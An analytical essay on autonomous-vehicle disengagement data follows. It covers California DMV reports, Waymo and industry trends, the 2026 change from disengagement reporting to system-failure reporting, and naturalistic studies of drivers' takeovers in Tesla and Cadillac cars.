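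Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and improved their forecasts by correcting for past errors. Later work follows individual vehicles. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses reports from December 2017 to November 2019, which give exact dates instead of monthly counts, for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. A model of this kind has the form

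$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

where $\lambda_i(t)$ is the expected rate of disengagements for vehicle $i$ at time $t$, $x_i(t)$ is how much the vehicle is driving, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the underlying rate after allowing for that driving. If $\lambda_0(t)$ falls, reliability is growing. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), this approach found reliability growth for some of the manufacturers.

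*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* defines every exit from automated mode as a failure, whoever initiates it. A model of total disengagements cannot distinguish better software from greater driver trust. If drivers became more willing to let the car continue, they would take over less often, and this would also appear in the model as reliability growth.

Google's figures by initiator are more useful here. Greater trust doesn't affect whether a car detects a broken wire, so it cannot directly explain the 89% fall in system-initiated disengagements. The figures also allow a rough test of whether human takeovers track system failures. If the two rates had stayed in proportion, the human-initiated rate would have fallen from 0.16 to about 0.02 per 1,000 miles, but it fell only to 0.13.

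Drivers may remember old failures, so the cumulative rates may be a better measure. From the end of the first report to the end of the second, the cumulative system-initiated rate fell by 54%, from 0.64 to 0.30 per 1,000 miles. The cumulative human-initiated rate fell by about 13%, which is still a weak response if failures were the main reason for takeovers. These figures don't rule out a smaller effect of trust, and fleet averages can't show whether drivers who had experienced a failure took over more often.

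The simulation filter creates a deeper problem for the trust explanation, because Google left out takeovers in situations the car would have handled, and a nervous driver will make many of those. Dixit and colleagues treat the 13 predicted collisions and 56 other safety-critical events as further evidence for the role of trust. I think these events are evidence against it, because a driver who prevents a collision may be responding to what the car is doing, however much they normally trust it.

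### Cumulative counts to 2019

*A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (Sinha et al., 2021) uses Google and Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2019 to plot cumulative system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements against cumulative automated miles. The slope of each curve is the number of disengagements per mile. The system-initiated curve flattened, which means those disengagements became rarer per mile, while the human-initiated curve became slightly steeper.

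The curves are based on the assumption that Google's "failure detection" category meant system-initiated and "safe operation" meant human-initiated. The study lists this as a limitation, but Waymo's 2016 report supports the assumption. It defines failure detection as the software handing control to the driver and safe operation as the driver taking control. It also gives reaction times only for the failures, since a driver who takes over voluntarily has no alert to react to. The labels identify the initiator well, at least up to 2016, though they cover only the disengagements that Waymo chose to report.

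The steepening curve for human-initiated disengagements is harder to accept, because it conflicts with Waymo's published totals. Waymo (2018) reported a total of 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2017, and Waymo (2019) reported 0.09 for 2018. Both totals include system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements, so the human-initiated rates cannot have exceeded them.

| Reporting year | Automated miles | Total per 1,000 miles | System-initiated | Human-initiated |
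| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 424,331 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 0.18 | Unknown | At most 0.18 |
| 2018 | About 1.2 million | 0.09 | Unknown | At most 0.09 |

The claim that drivers took over slightly more often per mile as the programme matured does not hold through 2018. The human-initiated rate could have risen in 2017, but by 2018 it was more than a quarter below its 2016 level, even if drivers initiated every disengagement that year. Waymo drove about as many miles in 2018 as in the three earlier reporting periods combined, so the human-initiated curve should have become noticeably flatter. Sinha and colleagues may have plotted data that differ from Waymo's totals, or described the curve too loosely.

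### Did trust fail to grow, or did drivers learn to act first?

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for their curves. Drivers' trust in the cars may not have grown, or drivers may have learned to recognise when the system was about to disengage and taken over first. Which is right depends on what would have happened if the drivers had waited.

Let $A$ be the set of situations in which the system would have disengaged if the driver had not acted, and let $M$ be the set in which the driver took over. The reports contain every situation in $M$, but only those situations in $A$ where the driver did not act first. With $S$ and $H$ as the numbers of system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements,

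$$S=|A|-|A\cap M|,\qquad H=|M|$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of situations in a set and $A\cap M$ contains the situations in both. Suppose that the system initiated 20 disengagements and drivers initiated 30. If the sets do not overlap, the system would have disengaged 20 times without the drivers. If every takeover came just before a system-initiated disengagement, it would have disengaged 50 times. If ten of the takeovers did, it would have disengaged 30 times.

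Sinha and colleagues infer that if drivers still take over as often per mile, they have not come to trust the system more. This assumes that drivers do not take over in situations where the system would have disengaged anyway. Under that assumption, a fall in system-initiated disengagements means that the technology has improved.

But the absence of overlap suggests another explanation for a steady takeover rate. It means that drivers take over when the system would not have disengaged by itself. Since Waymo reported only takeovers it judged necessary for safety, most of these would be cases where the car was about to make a mistake that the system had not detected. The rate could have stayed steady because engineers had not reduced these undetected mistakes, whether drivers' trust had grown, fallen or stayed the same.

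The explanation that drivers learned to act first assumes that $M$ lies entirely within $A$, so that every takeover prevents a system-initiated disengagement. As drivers gain experience, they recognise more of these situations in time, so the number of system-initiated disengagements falls even if the technology has hardly improved.

Waymo's first two reports can be used to check this. If every reported takeover prevented a system-initiated disengagement, the system would have disengaged $S+H$ times if the drivers had not taken over. That rate fell by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. If no takeover prevented one, the rate fell from 0.64 to 0.07.

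Sinha and colleagues think the truth lies between these extremes. If the overlap also differed between the two reports, the least favourable case for the technology would be no overlap in the first period and complete overlap in the second. Even then, the rate at which the system would have disengaged fell from 0.64 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles, a drop of about 70%. So among the reported events, drivers acting earlier cannot account for most of the fall.

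The early takeovers may be missing from the reports. If a driver took over just before the software would have handed back control safely, the engineers might have judged the takeover unnecessary and left it out. About 365 such takeovers in 2016 would explain the whole fall in the system-initiated rate. That is few compared with the many thousands of routine disengagements each year, but drivers would have had to predict communication failures and faulty sensor readings. They could plausibly predict a recurring problem at a particular junction, but not a wire about to break.

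Sinha and colleagues recommend that companies provide camera and sensor data from the time of each critical event. Such data could help engineers estimate whether the system was about to disengage when the driver acted. They also propose supplementing the existing reports with a survey that asks test drivers about their trust, so that researchers need not infer it from how often drivers take over.

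## California's later reports, 2018 to 2025, and the 2026 change of rules

In 2018, California replaced scanned disengagement reports, which each company formatted differently, with a common spreadsheet that had a column for who initiated each disengagement. Researchers could then count initiators across all companies without having to infer who acted first from labels such as Google's "failure detection".

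*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, by Zhang, Yang and Zhou, covers 14,282 disengagements from 2014 to 2020, so it still relies partly on the scanned reports. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, by Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), covers 39,273 disengagements in a file that runs to 2022. Khan and colleagues analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation.

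| Study | Period | Disengagements | System-initiated | Human-initiated | System share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 14,282 | Not given | Over 80% | Under 20% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 39,273 | 8,860 | 30,413 | 22.6% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 | 8,216 | 937 | 7,279 | 11.4% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2023 | 6,562 | 1,087 | 5,495 | 16.6% |

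(The two counts for 2023 add up to 6,582, which is 20 more than the stated total. The error changes the share by at most 0.3 percentage points.)

Test drivers initiated most of the disengagements in every row, but the share initiated by the system fell and then rose. Kohanpour and colleagues' file includes 2022, so subtracting Khan and colleagues' figures for that year leaves an estimated 7,920 system-initiated disengagements out of 31,060 in the earlier years, or 25.5%. The two studies differ by 87 disengagements for 2022, which hardly affects the estimate. The system's share was therefore about 25% before 2022, 11% in 2022 and 17% in 2023, so whether it appears to rise or fall depends on whether the data start in 2022 or 2019.

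### Which records each study kept

Boggs and colleagues dropped about 147,000 records from two testers to arrive at their 5,731 cases. Zhang and colleagues, who also dropped these testers' records, identify them as Apple and Uber. By 2022, Apple was giving technical causes for its disengagements instead of a single stock phrase, so Khan and colleagues could keep its reports, which made up 73% of that year's total. Comparing the 25% system share in the 5,731 cases with the 11.4% for 2022 therefore means comparing a sample without Apple to one that is mostly Apple.

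Zhang and colleagues also removed every report that described the cause in fewer than five words, which may have lowered the system share. Two of their examples of system-initiated disengagements, "Motion planning timed out" and "Follower Output Invalid", are too short to pass this filter, and software tends to produce terse messages like these. But the filter would also remove a driver's takeover described only as "operator takeover", so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

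Some of the older reports also do not identify who initiated a disengagement, and Zhang and colleagues entered "N/A" in those cases. One example is a Waymo disengagement from September 2017 for "a software discrepancy", the description Waymo had used for detected failures in 2016. If such records did not count towards either initiator, some of Waymo's system-initiated disengagements are missing and the human share of over 80% is a little too high.

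The study is more informative about how initiators relate to causes. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the disengagements to errors in the car's perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control. If drivers initiated more than 80% of the same disengagements, then in at least 55% of all disengagements the car made one of these errors and the driver acted first.

This does not show that the car would have done something dangerous in all those cases. A driver may take over as a precaution, and the company may later record the fault the driver was worried about.

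### A few companies supply most of the records

Kohanpour and colleagues' sample is the largest of the three, but four companies account for 70% of it: Toyota Research Institute (9,274 disengagements), Apple (7,696), Mercedes-Benz (7,024) and Lyft (3,626). Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Nuro, which all later operated cars without a test driver, together account for 4%. The overall share of system-initiated disengagements, 22.6%, therefore provides very little evidence about the most mature systems.

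Pooling disengagements generally causes this problem, because the companies with the least reliable cars contribute the most records. If two companies drive the same distance, and one company's cars disengage every 10 miles and the other's every 10,000, the first company counts a thousand times as much in the pooled share.

The same few companies also affect the disengagement rate. The mileages that Kohanpour and colleagues give for individual companies are implausible, because those for Waymo, Udelv, Pony.ai and Zoox add up to 15.8 million miles, while the total for all companies from 2019 to 2022 is 14 million. The yearly totals look more reasonable, and give about 6.4 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019, 3.5 in 2020, 1.2 in 2021 and 1.6 in 2022. Without the 5,982 reports Apple filed in 2022, the rate would have kept falling that year, to about 0.5.

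One can also use the yearly mileages to estimate separate rates for each initiator:

| Per 1,000 automated miles | Before 2022 | 2022 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System-initiated | 0.88 | 0.18 | −79% |
| Human-initiated | 2.58 | 1.43 | −45% |

Both rates fell, and the system-initiated rate fell more, as in Waymo's first two reports. But in the pooled data, some of the difference must come from changes in which companies were testing. For example, Apple's surge in 2022 probably kept the human-initiated rate high.

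(Only 983 disengagements in the file are from 2018. They probably all happened in December, since California's reporting year ran from December to November.)

### What happens without the "operator takeover" records

Kohanpour and colleagues put 15,155 disengagements, or 39% of the total, in a category called "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues had dropped two testers because of the same label. If drivers initiated all of these disengagements, as the name implies, removing them would leave 15,258 human-initiated and 8,860 system-initiated ones. The system share would rise from 22.6% to 36.7% without any change in the cars or the drivers.

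These records also affect how strongly a disengagement's cause seems to predict its initiator. Kohanpour and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 8,975 for cause and 619 for location. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if two variables were unrelated. The variable tested against cause and location has two categories, presumably the two initiators, since the tests have 5 degrees of freedom for six causes and 2 for three locations.

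With this many records, even a weak relationship will produce a large chi-squared value, so it helps to convert it to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. When one of the variables has two categories,

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. This gives 0.48 for cause and 0.13 for location, so the cause says much more about who acted first than the type of road does.

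But about half of the association between cause and initiator comes from the "operator takeover" category. If cause and initiator were unrelated, the system would have initiated about 3,419 of the 15,155 disengagements in this category. If it initiated none, the category contributes about 4,415 to the chi-squared value of 8,975. That half shows only that companies used "operator takeover" to describe takeovers by operators.

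The p-values are practically zero, but they add little because their calculation assumes that the 39,273 records are independent, and a company may use the same description thousands of times. Khan and colleagues found only 238 distinct descriptions among the 8,216 reports for 2022.

### Did the system share really rise from 2022 to 2023?

The share of disengagements initiated by the system rose from 11.4% in 2022 to 16.6% in 2023. System-initiated disengagements increased by 150, or 16%, while human-initiated ones fell by 1,784, or 25%. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in human-initiated disengagements accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the ratio of system-initiated to human-initiated disengagements.

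These are counts, so they don't show whether either kind became more common per mile. If companies drove over 16% more miles with test drivers in 2023 than in 2022, the system-initiated rate fell even though the count and the share both rose.

Apple's reports fell from 5,982 to 3,194 over the same period, while those from all other companies rose from 2,234 to 3,368. Apple's share of the total dropped from 73% to 49%. This alone could have raised the share of system-initiated disengagements, so the fall in human-initiated ones does not necessarily mean that drivers had come to trust the cars more.

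The pooled system share is a weighted average of the companies' own shares:

$$\text{pooled share}=\sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_j$ is company $j$'s own system share and $w_j$ is the fraction of all disengagements that it reports. The pooled share can change because the $s_j$ change or because the $w_j$ do. In an invented example with two companies, it rises when company A reports fewer disengagements:

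| | Year 1 | Year 2, same shares | Year 2, lower shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A's disengagements | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| Company A's system share | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Company B's disengagements | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Company B's system share | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Pooled system share | 12.5% | 17.5% | 16% |

In the middle column, the pooled share rises by 5 percentage points although neither company's share changes. In the last column, it rises even though both companies' shares fall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

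The numbers for 2022 and 2023 would fit this explanation exactly. Let $a$ be Apple's system share and $b$ the combined share of all the other companies, and assume that both stayed the same. Then

$$5982a+2234b=937,\qquad 3194a+3368b=1087$$

and the solution is $a = 5.6\%$ and $b = 27.0\%$. With these shares, the system would have initiated about 335 of Apple's disengagements and 602 of the others in 2022, and about 179 and 908 in 2023. The whole rise would come from Apple filing fewer reports and other companies filing more.

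Both values are plausible. The 27.0% is close to the 25.5% for the years before 2022, when Apple contributed far fewer reports. But this does not prove that the shares stayed constant, because Khan and colleagues do not split the initiators by company. Given the totals, Apple's system share could be anywhere from 0% to 15.7% in 2022 and from 0% to 34% in 2023, so a large change in either direction is possible.

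The group of other companies also changed in 2023. The number of companies reporting fell from 23 to 18, and Bosch was among the new ones. Motional's reported disengagements rose from 135 to 593, and hardware and software problems accounted for 90% of them in 2022 and 95% in 2023. In Chakraborty and Khattak's model, disengagements caused by such problems were much more likely to be system-initiated. If the system initiated a third of Motional's 458 additional disengagements, that would account for the entire increase of 150 in system-initiated disengagements.

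However, the system does not always initiate the disengagement when there is a hardware or software problem. Khan and colleagues attribute 1,580 disengagements in 2023 to such problems, but the system initiated only 1,087 disengagements of any kind that year. Drivers must therefore have initiated at least 493 of the 1,580, or 31%.

The share of disengagements on streets also fell, from about 60% of those with a recorded location in 2022 to 24% in 2023, when freeways, interstates and highways made up most of the rest. About a fifth of the 2022 reports are missing from the location counts, so the actual drop may be somewhat larger or smaller. The change in company mix could also explain much of the drop, because companies test in different places. Whatever the cause, drivers in 2023 were supervising the cars under different conditions.

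For these reasons, the rise from 11.4% to 16.6% is poor evidence about maturity. Finding out whether the system became more likely to act first would require following the same companies on similar roads.

### Following one company at a time

California kept its disengagement rules until 2026, so the 2024 and 2025 reports follow the same rules as those for 2022 and 2023. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro would be particularly useful to follow, because their systems are more mature than most and because a single company's share avoids the mix problem. However, such companies report few disengagements, which makes this difficult.

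Zoox reported 21 disengagements in 2022 and 4 in 2023. If the system had initiated one of those four, its share would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 81%.

Waymo's disengagement counts are larger, at 163 and 212. If the system initiated about 25% of them, its share would have to differ by more than about 9 percentage points between the two years to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting the increase that Boggs and colleagues call "marginal" would probably take many years of such data from a single company.

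Waymo's reported causes offer some indirect evidence. Khan and colleagues attribute 54% of its 2022 disengagements to control and 45% to perception, which leaves almost none for hardware and software. The communication, sensor and monitoring faults that dominated Google's first report seem to have largely disappeared by then. This fits Lv and colleagues' suggestion that developers fix basic faults early. However, the cause of a disengagement is distinct from who initiated it, and Waymo may also have changed how it described its disengagements.

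Khan and colleagues noticed such changes at several companies. Test drivers wrote their descriptions in response to prompts from their employers, and some of these prompts changed between 2022 and 2023. In Apple's reports, planning problems fell from 32% to 8% in a year, while prediction problems rose from 25% to 60%. Apple may have fixed its planner, but it may also have started to describe the same events differently. The initiator column is less open to interpretation than the causes, so its removal in 2026 is a loss.

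### The rules that California adopted in April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced the approval of new regulations in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations abolish the annual disengagement report and cover heavy trucks and traffic violations, among other subjects.

Companies that test with a driver must now report "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures" every month. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines these failures as malfunctions in the automated driving system or another vehicle system that prevent the automation from reliably doing its part of this task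 on a sustained basis. The definition also covers cases where the automation can still drive, but in a degraded way.

California DMV explains in its statement of reasons that a failure requires a monthly report only if the test driver took over in response to it. Companies do not have to report takeovers made for any other reason.

For each failure, the company gives the date and time, the coordinates to four decimal places, and a plain-language description of the cause. The cause must fit one of several categories, including software, hardware, weather, construction, loss of communication and the actions of other road users. The statement of reasons does not list the initiator among the required information.

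Some of the other changes will improve the data. Coordinates with four decimal places locate a failure to within roughly 10 metres, so researchers can work out the type of road themselves. The fixed categories should make causes easier to compare between companies. Companies must also report when they have no failures in a month, so that researchers can tell such a month from a missing report. Monthly mileage with and without test drivers must be reported separately, so researchers can calculate a failure rate for supervised driving alone.

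Companies file separate monthly reports on hard braking in automated mode on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. When they test without a driver, they report vehicle immobilisations instead of system failures.

The new reporting duties start 120 days after the regulations take effect. Some provisions took effect on 28 April 2026. If the 120 days run from that date, the duty to report system failures began on 26 August 2026.

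### Why the state dropped disengagements

California DMV proposed the new regulations in April 2025 and revised them twice after public comments. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied a revision, mentions comments in favour of reporting system failures instead of disengagements. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, so the number of disengagements has little to do with safety. The department accepted this argument and wrote that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of an automated driving system's safety.

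This is reasonable as a point about safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt will report more disengagements than one that encourages them to wait, even if its cars are safer. But precautionary takeovers are also some of the best available evidence of how willing drivers are to rely on a car, and the new reports omit them.

In its statement of reasons, the department also describes its old rule more broadly than the rule was written. It says companies had to report any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies interpreted the actual regulation so differently that some seem to have reported many precautionary takeovers, while Waymo filtered them out.

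The new definition could lead to the same problem, because it does not settle whether a mistake by a working system is a malfunction. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are working normally, but the software wrongly predicts that another car will give way and the test driver has to brake. One company might report this as a failure because the system could not drive reliably. Another might not report it, reasoning that nothing had malfunctioned. The category for the actions of other road users suggests that the department intends the broader meaning, but it does not require companies to use that meaning.

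Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021, which attributed 14% to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, meaning limits in what the system could perceive, predict or plan even when nothing was broken. A company that counted both would report about six times as many failures from the same events as one that counted only faults.

### Which comparisons are no longer possible

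The new reports don't record who initiated each disengagement, so nobody can use them to calculate the share initiated by the system, for one company or for all of them, or to tell whether human-initiated disengagements are falling faster than system-initiated ones. The number of failures can't be used as a count of system-initiated disengagements, because it includes failures that the driver noticed first.

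In the two Nissan cases, the car failed to perceive the vehicle ahead, but it detected its own failure in only one of them. The old reports distinguished the cases by whether the system or the human initiated the disengagement. Under the new rules, the company would report the detected failure and probably the other one too, but the required information would not distinguish them.

Another invented example shows how this affects the study of trust. Out of 100 disengagements, suppose that the system acts first in 20 failures, the driver acts first in 15 failures, and the other 65 are precautionary takeovers that the company would have reported under the old rules. Then either engineers make the alerts faster or drivers begin to trust the car more:

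| | At first | Faster alerts | More trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures, system acts first | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Failures, driver acts first | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 65 | 65 | 30 |
| System share under the old rules | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Failures reported under the new rules | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The old reports would have shown the system share rising by about the same amount in both cases. The two rates per mile could have helped distinguish the cases, since faster alerts would have raised the system-initiated rate, while more trust would have lowered only the human-initiated rate. The new reports would show 35 failures in every column.

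Comparing totals from before and after the change would also be misleading. A company that used to report 100 disengagements a year and now reports 35 failures may not have improved. The last full reporting year under the old scheme ended in November 2025. If the old reporting requirement lapsed before the new one began, some disengagements after that date may never appear in any public report.

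## Drivers of cars with partial or conditional automation

California's reports cover only test vehicles. Drivers don't have to report taking over from the automation in their own cars, so the evidence on ordinary drivers comes from interviews and from cars that researchers fitted with cameras and data recorders. Most of these studies covered only system-initiated or only human-initiated disengagements, or could not identify who initiated them. They explain a good deal about why each kind of disengagement happens, but they can't be used to estimate the share that the system initiates in cars on the road.

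A driver using partial automation (Level 2) has to supervise throughout and is likely to start most takeovers, while a user of conditional automation (Level 3) can wait for the system to request one. For that reason alone, the share of takeovers initiated by the system should be lower at Level 2 than at Level 3. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) quotes the SAE standard, under which a Level 2 driver decides when to switch the system on and off, and the system must disengage immediately when the driver wants it to. The standard reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3 and above. The study also uses it for Level 2 alerts, because a Level 2 driver also has to do whatever the system cannot.

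### Losing steering support or losing everything

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have recorded ordinary drivers over weeks or months. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) studied takeovers that drivers started themselves while using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The group's follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, modeled how long drivers look at one place and where they look next, using 290 non-critical, driver-initiated disengagements on highways.

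Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied disengagements initiated by the system instead of the driver. They lent a Cadillac CT6 to each of 14 drivers from the Boston area for a month. The cars had Super Cruise, a Level 2 system for mapped highways that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks which way they are facing. Over 5,514 miles, Super Cruise initiated 265 disengagements, about one every 21 miles.

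The 290 human-initiated and 265 system-initiated disengagements come from separate datasets with different cars and drivers, and the researchers chose in advance which initiator each dataset would cover. Neither number measures how often the other kind of disengagement happened in the same cars, so combining them into a system share of 48% would be a mistake.

Most of the 265 disengagements were also partial. In 89% of the 187 events that Gershon and colleagues analysed in detail, the car stopped steering but kept adaptive cruise control, which maintains the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The other 11% were full disengagements that went straight to manual driving. If the same split applied to all 265, there was a full disengagement about every 190 miles. A study that counts every loss of steering support would therefore report about nine times as many system-initiated disengagements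 as one that counts only full ones. To calculate the system-initiated share fairly, researchers would need to apply the same rule to takeovers by drivers, who can also turn off the steering support and keep the cruise control.

In the study, an event counted as system-initiated if Super Cruise issued an immediate takeover request. Triggers included sensor failures, construction zones, and drivers accelerating beyond what the cruise control could brake for. In the last case, the driver caused the request without choosing to end the automation.

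After asking the driver to take over, Super Cruise kept centring the car in its lane until the driver steered. Drivers took 2.4 seconds on average to steer when they had no hands on the wheel, and 1.8 seconds when they had at least one hand on it. The share of glances to the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before the request to 68% in the five seconds after it, while the share to the instrument cluster rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers also shifted their gaze from one place to another more often, with 845 shifts across all events in the ten seconds before the request and 1,218 in the ten seconds after it.

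*Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023) reports that after the automation disengaged itself, most drivers had a hand on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but their glances to the road only began to recover after 6.1 seconds. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were looking for the reason for the disengagement or checking which functions were still on. A driver who takes over by choice already knows the reason, so system-initiated disengagements may draw more attention away from the road, even if they are rarer.

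These results come from a small group with large differences between individuals. One driver experienced 52 system-initiated disengagements, about a fifth of the total, and at least one driver experienced none.

### Why timing does not identify the initiator

The dataset in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is much larger but has a different problem, which is that it mixes driving systems. It contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, recorded with software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about a third of the clips, openpilot also controlled the car. In the rest, it only logged data while the factory system drove.

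About 60% of these takeovers came just before a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or stop sign, so many had little to do with mistakes by the car. Drivers sometimes prefer to handle these maneuvers themselves even when the car can. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers. They made more of these lane changes manually than automatically, although they drove with Autopilot more than without it. If researchers counted all such takeovers as human-initiated, the system-initiated share would be low even for an excellent system.

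Wang and Zhou therefore concentrated on 6,206 takeovers in which the car was simply keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou warn that this timing does not show what caused a disengagement, so the figure may not be the human-initiated share. A driver might press the cancel button and brake only after the automation has disengaged. Braking might also come first but be a response to an alert, in which case the system initiated the takeover. The median gap between the driver's braking or steering and the disengagement was also only 0.08 seconds.

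A closer analysis covered 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In each case, the driver had not touched the controls in the three seconds before the gap began to shrink.

| Driver input around the disengagement | Events |
| --- | --- |
| Brake first | 209 |
| Steering, without a pedal | 18 |
| Accelerator first | 15 |
| Input only more than two seconds before | 54 |
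| No recorded input | 12 |

The last 12 are the most likely to be system-initiated, but some could have happened because the driver pressed a button. The released data include alert states, which might help separate system-initiated from human-initiated disengagements, though the available signals differ between cars.

The study is more informative about what makes drivers step in. It uses a measure called looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance:

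$$\Lambda=\frac{c}{s}$$

A car that closes at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.10 per second. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to estimate what the looming value would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second. For each 0.01 per second of looming above this estimate, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

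If the human model in the example would have reduced the looming to 0.08, the excess is 0.02 and the odds are about 45% higher. The measure improved predictions only slightly, and other factors may explain part of the association. Still, the association is consistent with drivers taking over when the car brakes later than they would. If so, a software update that made the car brake earlier should reduce human-initiated disengagements, even if drivers trusted the car no more than before.

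### What Tesla users say about their takeovers

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system extended from highways to other roads. Respondents answered separate questions about why they disengaged the automation and when it disengaged itself.

Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail, often before it had tried the manoeuvre. Others disliked what it was doing, such as braking hard for no visible reason, steering jerkily, changing lanes unnecessarily, or creeping forward at junctions. Some took over when a passenger felt uncomfortable or when they thought the car's behaviour would confuse or anger the drivers around them. Some enjoyed driving or were in a hurry.

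The automation disengaged itself when it detected that the driver was paying too little attention or that the car was going over the limit. It also disengaged in bad weather, on curves, on hills, at intersections and on roads with missing lane markings. Drivers took over in these weather and road conditions too.

Some disengagements don't fit well as either system-initiated or human-initiated, because the driver physically ends the automation without choosing to take control. Tesla drivers could show that they were holding the wheel by turning it slightly, but a few turned it too hard and switched off the automation by accident. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which follows two drivers over 98 trips with Autopilot, finds that even small steering movements and speed changes caused disengagements. The number of accidental disengagements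 probably depends on how much force the software allows before it disengages.

Nordhoff's framework treats 35 reasons as predictors of disengagement. An earlier version, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, describes the driver and the automation as equal agents that assess each other. "Agents" may overstate what a torque sensor does, but the idea is useful because the car's checks on the driver are a separate function that may not change even when better driving software removes a driver's reasons to step in.

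The interviews identify reasons for disengagements but don't measure how often each one occurs. Nordhoff reports 138 mentions of actual or expected failures and 19 of complacency, but the counts come from a program that searched the transcripts for pairs of related words close together. A driver who described one frightening turn three times could add three mentions, while a disengagement that happened every day might add only one. The respondents also came from online Tesla communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers, so their reasons may not be typical of all owners.

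### When the car withdraws because the driver is inattentive

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how new users respond to Autopilot's attention reminders. Fourteen drivers with no experience of partial automation each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. (The paper uses "disengagement" for the driver's inattention, which is a different meaning from the one here.)

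If the car did not detect enough force on the steering wheel, it first showed a message and a flashing blue light. It then sounded a short tone, followed by two tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the drive. The car could skip some of these steps. The driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel, in which case the automation continued without a disengagement.

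Over the month, drivers spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, which led to more first reminders. But they responded to the reminders faster, so fewer escalated. There were 3,858 reminder events and only 16 lockouts, which became rarer over time. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road without triggering the responses they really disliked.

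*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, reports that 20 volunteers increasingly used electronic devices and took both hands off the wheel over a month of driving with driver assistance.

How often the car withdraws for inattention depends on the number of first reminders and on the fraction that escalate all the way:

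$$W=A\times q$$

Here $W$ is the number of withdrawals over some distance, $A$ the number of first reminders and $q$ the fraction that end in a withdrawal. Overreliance raises $A$. In Mueller and colleagues' study, learning lowered $q$ enough to reduce $W$, but that effect may not continue. A driver who falls asleep cannot respond to a tone, however well they know the sequence, and drivers may be more likely to fall asleep after months of relying on the car.

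An invented example shows what would happen to the system share if withdrawals did rise while the software got better at driving:

| Per 10,000 miles | Early | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car reaches a limit or detects a fault | 6 | 3 |
| Car withdraws for inattention | 2 | 6 |
| Driver takes over | 72 | 36 |
| System share | 10% | 20% |

The car reaches its limits half as often, and drivers take over half as often, but the system-initiated share doubles. The system-initiated rate also rises, from 8 to 9 per 10,000 miles. Without the withdrawals for inattention, the share would have stayed at 7.7%. Studies that use the share to examine driving software should therefore exclude these withdrawals or report them separately. Such withdrawals are probably less common in California's data, because watching the road is part of a test driver's job.

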